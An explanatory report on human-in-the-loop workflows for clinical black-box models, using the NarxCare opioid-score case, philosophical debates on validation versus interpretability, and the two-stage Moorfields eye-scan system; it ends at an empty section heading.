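# Human-in-the-loop workflows for traceable clinical decisions with black-box models and human-interpretable features

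## Why is it hard to answer for a decision made with a black-box model?

Hospitals, clinics and pharmacies use software that estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of sepsis or of an overdose, and shows the estimate to whoever is treating them. Some of this software uses a black-box model, which means no one can follow in useful detail how it gets from input to output. One response is a human-in-the-loop workflow, in which the model stays opaque but a person must review or approve its output before it takes effect. In the workflows this report covers, the reviewer is given human-interpretable features, which are quantities or findings that a clinician can understand and check against the patient, the scan or the record. Supporters claim that this lets people answer for a decision even though nobody understands the whole model. A case from Michigan illustrates what answering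 for a decision involves.

### A patient with a high score

In July 2020 Kathryn, a 32-year-old psychology student, went to hospital with severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. Doctors admitted her, watched for an ovarian cyst and gave her opioids by drip. On the fourth day a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, that some scores in her chart were very high and that she needed "help that is not pain-related". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist ended her care by letter, citing a report from the NarxCare database. This account comes from WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021).

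NarxCare, formerly a product of Appriss and now of Bamboo Health, draws on the registries in which US states log prescriptions of controlled drugs. Its report on a patient shows the doctor charts of the prescription history, with a few three-digit scores at the top. One of these, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 0 to 999 and estimates the risk of accidental death by overdose, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

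Kathryn wanted to know why her scores were high. Her only other doctor was a psychiatrist. She took a benzodiazepine, a sedative that adds to the danger of opioids, but that hardly seemed enough reason to lose a doctor. She eventually found another possible explanation. She owned two elderly rescue dogs in poor health, and their vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates. Such prescriptions go under the owner's name, so in the registry she would have looked like someone collecting drugs, some at very high doses, from many doctors. This explanation is plausible, but nobody confirmed it. Appriss says that pets very rarely raise a score, and it is unclear which score the hospital acted on. A year later she was still trying to clear her record.

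### What makes the model a black box

NarxCare is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations to help them decide on a patient's care. Such software has existed for decades. Many older systems apply fixed rules that a doctor can read, while many newer ones use predictive models fitted to large sets of patient records.

The 2026 essay *Stop comparing spells* gives the example of a model that reports a 73% probability of sepsis within six hours for a patient. The model calculates this from hundreds of variables using millions of learned parameters. An engineer could trace every multiplication and still be unable to give a medical reason for the result. If the patient looks well, the decision to escalate care depends on whether the model has picked up an early sign of decline or a quirk of its training data, and a clinician can't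 tell which from the probability alone.

NarxCare is opaque for a different reason. In 2023 Bamboo Health released technical documents describing the overdose score as a logistic regression, one of the simplest predictive models there is. It has the form

log-odds of the outcome = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the patient, such as the number of prescribers in the past two years, and each b is a fixed weight. Anyone with all the weights and inputs could work out how much a few extra prescribers had added to Kathryn's score. But key elements of the model remain proprietary. When Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild it from the published description, using California's registry and a large set of insurance claims, their models reached a precision of between 0.01 and 0.32. (Precision is the share of flagged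 patients who really have the outcome.) The company reports 0.75.

That gap does not show that NarxCare is wrong, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it does. Some of the difference could arise because their models predicted treatment for opioid addiction or a recorded diagnosis, while the company's models predicted death by overdose. Undisclosed features or data processing could also contribute. An outsider has no way to find out which of these explains the gap.

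A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to understand, and the two problems need different remedies. Publishing a secret logistic regression in full would show how it works, but publishing a network with millions of parameters would do little to explain it. Both kinds of model look much the same to the doctor at the bedside, who gets a number with no usable way to trace the reasons for it.

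Researchers have mostly tried to supply that path in one of two ways. One is to use an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow, such as a short logistic regression with public weights. The other is to use a separate method to explain the prediction afterwards, for example with a heat map of the parts of an image that supported it. Such a post hoc explanation only approximates the model's calculation, and the 2026 review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* warns that the approximation may be unstable or misleading. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* that different explanation methods can disagree about the same model. They relay the argument that interpretable models should be the default where stakes are high, but accept that deep learning is sometimes indispensable,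 for instance in medical imaging. In a good deal of medicine, then, someone will still have to answer for decisions made with a black-box model.

### What an answer requires

Clinicians seem to see explainability as a way to justify their decisions to others, such as patients and colleagues. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports this view from interviews with ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They wanted to know which variables lay behind a prediction, and they would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. The sample was small and favourable to such tools, which all ten already knew, but these clinicians wanted the kind of justification that Kathryn could not get.

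Answering for a decision takes more than a good explanation. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards what the model received and produced, who checked it and why they acted. Accountability means that an identified person or body has to explain a decision when asked and bear its consequences. Meaningful human oversight is review by someone with the information, skill, time and authority to detect and change a wrong output. The European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, which Portincasa and colleagues recommend for clinical use, also treats these three separately. It places traceability under transparency, links accountability to audits and redress, and includes clear ways to override the model under oversight. An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the model's output.

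These don't always come together, though people often talk as if they do. If Kathryn's hospital had logged the scores, the registry entries behind them, the name of whoever opened the report and the reason for stopping the opioids, an investigator could probably have traced the scores to the dogs in an afternoon. The hospital would still have sent her home in pain, because nobody with the power to stop it questioned the entries first. The log would not have obliged anyone to explain the decision either.

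In practice, hospitals often don't even have the log. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2025) found very few incident reports that named AI as a cause or contributing factor, but cautioned that the true number could be higher because staff may not realise that a device uses AI. England's health safety investigator also sees signs that routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026).

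Kathryn's case is closer to accountability without the rest. Her gynaecologist was an identifiable professional who could lose their licence, and had put the decision in a letter. But a doctor in that position could not explain how the score arose. Appriss maintained that only a doctor can determine a patient's treatment. However, McElfresh and colleagues found marketing material that described the scores as only for "raising awareness", alongside user guides that recommended specific actions for particular ranges of score. A doctor could therefore cite the guides, and Appriss the marketing material, to shift responsibility to the other.

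Human oversight worked in one case at an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, an AI system flagged sepsis, and the protocol called for a rapid infusion of fluids. The nurse, Adam Hart, noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway. Hart refused, and a physician who happened to overhear the argument changed the treatment. Hart had the information and the skill but needed the physician's authority to change the order.

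A clinician caught the error, but public accounts differ, so an outsider cannot say for certain how the patient was then treated. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid volume. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the patient got a slow infusion of fluids. Her chart may well settle the matter, but the hospital would not comment on the case.

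Requiring a human to look at the output guarantees none of this. Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima, belongs to a class of device in Britain whose outputs a clinician must review before they enter a patient's record. Factual errors about one patient still got into the record, and Fortune (2025) reported that the medical practice appeared not to have dealt with them first.

### The proposal and its conditions

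The workflow proposal tries to give the human something better than a yes-or-no button. The designers leave the black-box model as it is. They find a point on the path from patient to recommendation where the information takes the form of human-interpretable features, and they show those features to a clinician, who confirms, corrects or rejects them before anyone acts. The system keeps a record. Interpretability can sit in any of three places:

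- In the inputs: a model that predicts survival in ovarian cancer takes in the size of the tumour's cell nuclei, which a pathologist can measure on the slide.
- In an intermediate representation, which is what a model produces between raw input and final output: software turns an eye scan into a labelled map of the tissues, and an ophthalmologist inspects the map before trusting the referral advice that follows from it.
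- In the output: a model outlines a suspicious area on a mammogram, and the radiologist examines that area and decides.

A feature needs more than a name to count as human-interpretable. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) describes ovarian cancer work that also uses the texture of the omentum, a sheet of fatty tissue in the abdomen, as computed from CT scans. A radiologist can see the omentum but would struggle to confirm a texture statistic by eye. Outputs also differ in how easily they can be checked. A radiologist can test an outlined area against the image, but can only accept or veto a figure of 73% given on its own. *From image to insight*, a 2025 paper on heart ultrasound, judges it insufficient for a clinician simply to veto a black box.

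*The key to an effective AI-powered digital pathology* (2022) makes a closely related proposal for pathology. It rejects "end-to-end" systems, which go from raw data to an answer in one step, in favour of a shared workflow that keeps the contributions of pathologist and machine distinct. The 2026 review *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* acknowledges that the best way to arrange the exchange between pathologist and machine is unsettled.

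The proposed workflow is meant to let someone check each decision before it takes effect and reconstruct it later. Kathryn's doctor would have gone through the prescriptions with her, removed the ones for the dogs, asked for a new score and written down why. But a bad model would still give bad answers, even if a doctor verified every input and documented the decision. The workflow also would not explain the model's inner workings, such as why it weighs prescribers as it does, or show whether its scores help patients. McElfresh and colleagues found in 2023 that no one had evaluated the overdose score's effect on patients, although researchers had run randomised evaluations of STORM, a comparable tool of the US Veterans Health Administration.

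Even the narrower promise holds only under four conditions.

1. The features are correct. If Kathryn's explanation is right, hers were not: the prescriptions were real, but the patients were dogs.
2. The features carry the decision, meaning that the output depends on what the clinician sees and not on something off the screen. Appriss's promotional material mentioned medical claims, health records and criminal justice data as possible sources for the overdose score. The company later told WIRED that the scores used registry data alone. A doctor reading the prescription list could not tell which was true.
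3. The clinician can check the features, and does. NarxCare displays the prescription history right under the scores, so some of the material for a check was already there. But a single number invites a doctor to react to a label instead of reviewing the data, a danger that the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* describes, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, pulls the same way. Time matters too. Under US law, one test of whether decision support software escapes regulation as a medical device is whether clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out. In applying it, the regulator will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software,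 the National Law Review notes.
4. Someone records the check: what the clinician saw, what they changed and why. Without that, the next doctor to open Kathryn's file meets the same score and starts again from nothing.

Of these, the clinician has the least control over whether the decision depends on the features. A doctor can ask Kathryn about her prescriptions or call the vet. But to find out whether her score would have fallen without the dogs' entries, someone has to remove them and run the model again. To trust the display in general, they would have to do this for many patients.

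## Can a clinician justify a decision without knowing how the model works?

No doctor on a ward will rerun a model over many patients to find out what drives its scores, and some philosophers and developers think doctors don't need to. On this view, doctors can justify relying on a model as they would justify relying on a blood test or a drug, because other people have tested it, it works, and they are using it for the purpose that was tested.

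### The case for relying on validation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should come before explanation in medical AI. Knowledge of why treatments work is patchy, he says, so doctors rely more on evidence that something works than on theories of how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. He would judge an AI model the same way, by how well it performs against the available alternatives. If an opaque model is more accurate than one that people can follow, choosing the simpler model means more wrong diagnoses, and those who choose it must show what patients get in return. Without such a benefit, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument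 before disputing it.

The history of breast surgery supports London's argument. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. They could have explained each operation to a patient or a court, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a more general form, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. The staff can trust a dose because the system is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

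- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of some simplification in it.
- Track record: they look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and its results.

None of this requires anyone to look inside the model, and Durán and Jongsma doubt that doing so would help as much as people expect. If a second program shows how the first reached its answer, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may ignore important variables or group them misleadingly. A third program would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against explanations that come from a separate opaque program, but a much weaker one against a short scoring system that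 a doctor can work through on paper, because there is no second program to trust.

The two philosophers acknowledge that although a reliable output justifies a belief, it does not by itself justify an action. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm, but each owes the parents a reason for treating or waiting, and that reason comes from weighing the risk of sepsis against those side effects.

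Durán and Jongsma, who defend the use of black-box models, think a doctor can be responsible for a decision made with an algorithm without understanding how it works, just as doctors are responsible for their use of MRI scanners that few of them could explain. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that a physician should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and should understand the input data and its quality. These requirements already cover a fair part of what the workflow proposal asks for.

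### Is a model like a laboratory test?

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, compare models with laboratory tests. They developed Sepsis Watch, a deep learning tool that helps hospital staff detect sepsis early. A doctor who orders a blood test often can't say how the laboratory produces the result. But the doctor knows the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) and its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears), and regulators hold laboratories to standards of reliability. It was also unclear what a correct explanation would look like for sepsis, because experts disagree about how to define it and do not fully understand how it develops. The team therefore did not insist on explanations and prioritized documentation and testing the model at their own institution.

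The comparison holds up to a point. A potassium test measures one substance in one tube of blood. The doctor can order a repeat and knows a common source of error: red cells can burst in the tube and leak potassium, which raises the reading. A sepsis score is a forecast that a model makes from many measurements, and some of its errors may have causes that nobody has thought of.

Error rates show the difference more exactly. If p is the share of patients who have the condition, then the precision of a test is

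precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so half of its positives are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, and about 8% of its positives are right. The meaning of a positive result therefore depends on how common the disease is, even for an excellent laboratory test. A doctor who knows roughly how common it is can allow for that, provided sensitivity and specificity stay about the same.

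A clinician who doesn't know how a model works may be unable to justify a decision based on it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that judges how severe a cancer is. It has learned that patients from a postcode where a factory releases toxins tend to have worse disease, so it tends to rate their cancers as serious when their scans are unclear. The factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model may keep rating these patients' cancers as serious, and surgeons may then remove tumours that would never have done any harm. Hardly anyone would notice, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

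They use the same point against the aspirin comparison. Aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. A developer can prevent that by freezing the model at release, but a frozen model would still become unreliable when the factory closed. Reliability can also vary by place. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

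Black-box models differ from laboratory tests in degree. Laboratory tests also perform differently in early and late disease, and their machines drift. Laboratories run control samples and recalibrate to correct for this. A hospital could similarly check a model on its own patients, repeat the check regularly and forbid untested uses. A hospital that does all this can give a decent justification for using the model at all.

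Local validation does less to justify believing the model about one particular patient. Suppose that careful local testing shows 90% of a model's alerts to be right. A nurse looking at an alert then knows that it has a one in ten chance of being wrong, but not whether it is wrong for this patient. To do better than that average, the nurse needs information about the patient to compare with the alert, such as the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed in Nevada. Validation does not supply this information, and the more a model gives the clinician to compare with the patient, the better the chance of finding it.

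### The case for models that people can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the opposite view. According to Durán and Jongsma, she wants to exclude black-box algorithms from highly sensitive practices such as medicine and build interpretable models instead.

Researchers found that a neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death ranked those with asthma as safer than average. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have sent home people in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see the weight it gave asthma and correct it.

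A defender of London's view can reply that the network was right about deaths under normal care. The mistake would have been to use its predictions to decide who needed care, and a proper test of that use would have exposed the problem. That is true, but somebody first has to think of running the test, and seeing a strange weight on asthma can prompt them to do so.

Rudin makes a longer case with fertility specialists and philosophers in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021). In IVF, an embryologist typically has two to four embryos that have reached the right stage and chooses one to transfer. Several groups have trained models to make that choice. Clinics need help choosing between embryos that all look viable, and the paper first shows that the published accuracy figures reveal little about how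 well the models do this. One model, IVY, had an AUC of 0.93. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But most of the embryos in the data were so poor that any embryologist would have discarded them, and much of the model's score came from ranking good embryos above hopeless ones. Another model sorted good from poor embryos with almost 97% accuracy, but the test left out embryos of fair quality.

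This is an objection to bad validation, and an interpretable model with the same test results would deserve no more trust. Afnan and colleagues accept this. They want randomised trials of both interpretable and black-box models, but when they wrote, they could find no published trial of either.

Their objections to opacity itself concern values and authority. Male and female embryos may develop at slightly different rates in the first days, so a model could favour one sex without anyone intending it, and a couple who wanted to leave that to chance would not find out. An embryologist would have a better chance of spotting this bias during selection if the model used interpretable features, whereas detecting it in a black box might take a large statistical study years later. Véliz and colleagues raise a similar worry about chemotherapy, where a recommendation may contain a hidden judgement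 about how much pain is worth how much extra life, which the patient can't question.

Afnan and colleagues also warn of "machine paternalism", in which the clinician formally makes the final decision but follows the model in practice, having no grounds on which to challenge it and perhaps fearing the legal consequences of trying. However, they say that a couple's autonomy depends on the risks, the benefits and how certain these are, and that the rate at which the cells divide is not relevant to it. On this view, interpretability mainly benefits the embryologist, who can use it to disagree with the model.

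Hatherley and colleagues dispute London's inference that a more accurate model will benefit patients more. A more accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it and respond to it well. If doctors ignore a black box because they distrust it, a less accurate model that they understand may do more good. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, and for that purpose it didn't have to be very accurate. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a preference for accurate black boxes could be a lethal prejudice too. They also question whether interpretability requires giving up accuracy.

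Doctors seem to want reasons. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about hypothetical decision support systems. Several compared the AI with a colleague. They could ask a colleague for reasons and discuss them, but with the AI, one respondent said, "it ends with a suggestion". Most of the physicians had little experience of such systems, so the interviews are evidence of what they expected to need, but not that explanations would improve their decisions. The argument that explanations benefit patients depends on whether decisions do improve, which is an empirical question that philosophers cannot settle.

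### Why a heat map does not justify a diagnosis

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) advises against the compromise of keeping an accurate black box and adding a post hoc explanation. The explanation is fitted to the model's output, while the black box still makes the decision. Users come away thinking that they understand the model better than they do, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", as HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports. A substantial share of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved are black boxes, so requiring an explanation for every device would, for now, mostly mean requiring post hoc explanations.

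Even a heat map that was perfectly faithful to the model would be of limited use at the moment of decision. Hatherley and colleagues describe a breast scan that a model classes as high risk, with the most influential areas highlighted. A radiologist who disagrees learns which areas influenced the classification, but not which features in them mattered or why those features should indicate cancer. An explanation of how the model reached its conclusion doesn't justify that conclusion, because a justification has to show that the conclusion is a good one.

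The maps also often point to the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which heat-map tools consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. A radiologist can't tell from a misplaced highlight whether the map misrepresents the model or the model relied on something other than the lesion.

Explanations also do not reliably move clinicians' trust in the right direction. According to the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, they may raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how software presents them and how clinicians interpret them.

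The features in the workflow proposal can be confused with a heat map because both may appear as coloured regions on a scan. A labelled tissue map is meant to show what is in the patient's eye, such as fluid under part of the retina, so an ophthalmologist can look at the scan and disagree. A heat map is meant to show which pixels influenced the model's output, and the ophthalmologist has no comparable way to check whether it is right.

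### Meaningful human control

Both sides in this debate want a human to stay in charge, but neither has yet said what that requires. The most developed account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set it out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions and has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

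The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Getting the right result once is not enough. The system must also be such that it would have behaved differently if the relevant facts or reasons had been different. The two philosophers adapt this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a method tracks a fact P if

- the method would not indicate P if P were false, and
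- the method would indicate P if P were true.

In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Someone then noticed that nearly all of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and that the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, but its perfect score on the original kind of photograph did not reveal this.

In their account, the system includes the people and procedures around the software. This makes the Nevada case more troubling than it first looks. The emergency department responded to the strongest reason against rapid fluids, the patient's kidney failure, only because one nurse refused an order and a physician happened to be within earshot. On another evening the same patient might well have received the infusion, so the department was not tracking that reason, even though it reached a better decision.

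The tracing condition concerns who can answer for the result. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) applies the account to medicine and requires at least one person in the system, and ideally more, who understands what the technology can really do and is aware of their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The name comes from tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but they are responsible because they decided to drink when they knew they would drive. In a hospital, responsibility may likewise trace back from the doctor at the bedside to the committee that bought the model.

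Pozzi and Santoni de Sio stress that having a human in the loop with some power to affect the system does not automatically meet these conditions. They also count patients among those whose reasons the system should respond to. Kathryn's account of her own prescriptions apparently carried less weight than a database score. A pain patient in that position cannot bring a relevant reason into the decision.

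As worded, tracing requires a person to understand what the system can actually do, which is less than understanding how it works. A pharmacist can know what a drug does, in whom and at what risk, without knowing its mechanism. The equivalent for a model would be knowing which task it was built for, which patients it has been tested on, how often it fails on them, and when it is likely to fail more often. Good validation provides most of this, but the requirement is still serious because the person has to know about failures like the snow example before they can watch for them.

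An ophthalmologist can inspect a tissue map to confirm that the software read a patient's eye correctly, but this check doesn't show whether the next stage gives the fluid the right weight, or whether anyone tested that stage on similar patients. In the pneumonia case, a doctor could have confirmed that a patient had asthma and still approved a dangerously low risk score.

Feature checking helps more with tracking. It lets clinicians routinely bring what they know about the patient into the decision, which is better than depending on who overhears an argument. But this works only if correcting a feature changes the model's output.

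The rest of the understanding has to come from elsewhere in the organisation. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, studied breast cancer screening and the meetings in which teams plan cancer treatment. They found that clinicians make themselves accountable to their colleagues and institution as part of ordinary work, and they argue that clinicians use whatever account an AI gives as material for their own. A radiologist in such a meeting might say, "I checked the outlined area, it matches the scan, and our department tested this software on our own patients last year." The radiologist can say this without knowing the network's parameters, but someone in the department must have run the test.

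If the work is spread in this way, the vendor may understand the model's limits while the doctor carries the responsibility, so that nobody meets both halves of the tracing condition. The dispute over NarxCare looks much like this, since the company pointed to the doctor and the doctor could point to the company's guides.

### What the workflow takes from each side

The workflow proposal follows London, Durán and Jongsma in allowing the use of black-box models. Nobody has to explain how a network turns a scan into a tissue map, as long as someone has measured the map's accuracy on the hospital's own equipment and patients. The proposal also follows Rudin, Hatherley and their colleagues in requiring that clinicians be able to challenge, on medical grounds, whatever information they receive.

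Afnan and colleagues describe a design that would satisfy much of both. One group has built separate neural networks that each extract a different piece of information about an embryo, such as a measurement, that an embryologist can check directly. If a simple scoring system combined these pieces, a person could follow every step from the measurements to the recommendation, and only the measuring would remain opaque. Afnan and colleagues say they could potentially recommend such a system.

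In many workflows, one black-box model extracts the features and a second turns them into a recommendation. The clinician can then vouch for the features, but can justify the recommendation drawn from them only by citing the second model's validation record.

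## How can a model be built in stages that a clinician can inspect?

The best-known system that chains two models in this way reads eye scans to judge how urgently a patient with suspected retinal disease needs to see a specialist. Researchers from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built it, and De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. The system is old by now, but later designs follow the same plan. Its developers also compared it with a one-step network and tested it on scans from an unfamiliar scanner.

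### From scan to map to referral

The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which works like ultrasound but uses near-infrared light. It produces a three-dimensional picture of the retina, in this case a stack of 128 slices. Software has difficulty reading these scans because the same tissue looks different on different machines and the same disease looks different in different patients. An end-to-end network must learn to handle both kinds of variation at once, whereas De Fauw and colleagues used a separate network for each.

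1. A segmentation network gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels. Most of the labels are for normal anatomy or for signs of disease, such as fluid inside the retina or underneath it. Three are for artefacts, such as the gap that a blink leaves in the picture. The result is a tissue map.
2. A classification network takes in the map, without the scan, and calculates probabilities for a set of diagnoses and for four referral suggestions: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. The most urgent diagnosis determines the suggestion. New blood vessels growing under the retina, which can destroy sight quickly, make a referral urgent.
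3. A viewer shows the clinician the suggestion, the probabilities, the volume of each tissue and the map itself, which the clinician can compare with the scan slice by slice.

The two networks needed different training data. For the first, ophthalmologists traced the tissues by hand on about three slices from each of 877 scans. This took about as much work as tracing 21 scans completely, but covered a far wider range of eyes. For the second, the researchers used 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, each with a diagnosis and a referral decision. These scans didn't need tracing by hand because the first network produced their tissue maps.

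One published case shows how an ophthalmologist could use the map. An 84-year-old man had geographic atrophy, a gradual loss of retinal tissue, and needed only a routine referral. The system detected the atrophy but suggested an urgent referral because of possible new vessels. The map showed a patch of material under the retina that can be a trace of earlier vessel growth, so an ophthalmologist could look for the patch on the scan and decide whether it justified an urgent referral. The map doesn't prove that the classification network relied on that patch, because this second network is also a black box. Its input is a reduced version of the map that still has about 4.5 million labelled points, and it may well use patterns among them that no ophthalmologist would look for.

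For drusen (small deposits under the retina) and epiretinal membrane (a thin layer of scar-like tissue on top of the retina), the researchers left out the second network and predicted each condition directly from its volume in the map. The AUC was 0.97 for both. A clinician can follow this version of the second step completely because its only input is that volume.

### Five maps of the same eye

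In some parts of a scan, nobody can tell from the image which tissue is present. A single segmentation map would hide this, because it gives every point one label whether or not the image is clear. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained the segmentation network five times, with different random starting values and the training scans in a different order. The five resulting maps agree where the image is clear and often differ where it isn't. The viewer can play them one after another, so the doubtful regions visibly change.

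Five classification networks then process each of the five maps. The system averages the 25 results:

p = (1/25) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that classification network j calculates from map i.

In a case that the researchers present as a failure, something cloudy in the eye had weakened the scan's signal in one spot. Some of the five networks labelled the spot as a partial-thickness macular hole, a defect in the centre of the retina, and the system's output varied between a normal eye and a routine referral. An ophthalmologist who saw the hole in only some of the maps, always over the same dim patch of the scan, would have good reason to doubt that the hole was real.

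Agreement among the maps is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the five networks have the same design and learned from the same tracings. They can all make the same mistake, and a clinician who checks only the regions where the maps differ will miss it.

### Does the extra stage cost accuracy?

The researchers tested the system on 997 new patients. They determined the correct referral from each patient's later records, and had four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields judge the same scans. The system was wrong for 55 patients, or 5.5%. The two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, which was not significantly different from the system, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight did about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation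 only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to predict the referral directly from the raw scan. It had nearly the same architecture as the second stage, learned from the same 14,884 cases, and also had an error rate of 5.5%.

This result bears on London's argument that transparency may lead to wrong diagnoses. Here the inspectable map did not measurably reduce accuracy, though it required the labour of tracing 877 scans. But this is one comparison, on one task and one type of scanner. The researchers also built the end-to-end network as a benchmark for their own design, so someone trying to build the best possible end-to-end network might have done better.

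The 2022 review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* describes a lung cancer study in which Sadhwani and colleagues used microscope slides to predict how many mutations a tumour carries. One model used nine tissue patterns that pathologists already recognise, and another learned directly from the images. A hybrid that combined both with clinical variables did best, although some of the other versions were close. If this result is common, developers will be tempted to add a few features that clinicians can't interpret in order to gain a little accuracy. Clinicians would then be checking only part of what the prediction depends on.

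### What happened on a new scanner

De Fauw and colleagues next tried the system on scans of 116 patients from a different manufacturer's machine. It suggested the wrong referral for 46.6% of them. The new machine's scans had higher contrast, and the segmentation network labelled the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina. The maps were visibly disordered, and the five versions differed greatly from one another.

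The researchers then had ophthalmologists trace slices from 152 scans made on the new machine. They retrained the segmentation network on the old and new slices, without changing the classification network. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. Five retina specialists, who also had the notes and photographs, made between two and four errors each on the same patients.

The repair is good evidence that the fault was in the maps, because better maps alone would not have reduced the error rate so far if the classification network had been part of the problem. The repair also saved a great deal of work, since the team needed no new scans with referral labels. De Fauw and colleagues do not report how the end-to-end network performed on the new machine. It might have failed just as badly, but its only visible output would have been wrong referrals, which would not show whether the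 problem was in reading the image or in judging the disease.

A smaller fault than this may be harder to see. On 61 scans from a third manufacturer's machine, the original system was wrong 16.4% of the time, and retraining with six traced scans reduced that to 9.8%. The original error rate was about three times the usual one, but maps from such a system could look mostly right, with only a few mislabelled patches.

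Nobody tested whether a clinician would notice either kind of fault. The eight experts in the main test worked from the scans and notes, without the system's maps or suggestions, so the study compared their performance with the system's. The developers recognised the disordered maps, but they already knew that nearly half of the referrals were wrong, whereas a busy optometrist would see one map at a time.

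### What became of the eye-scan system

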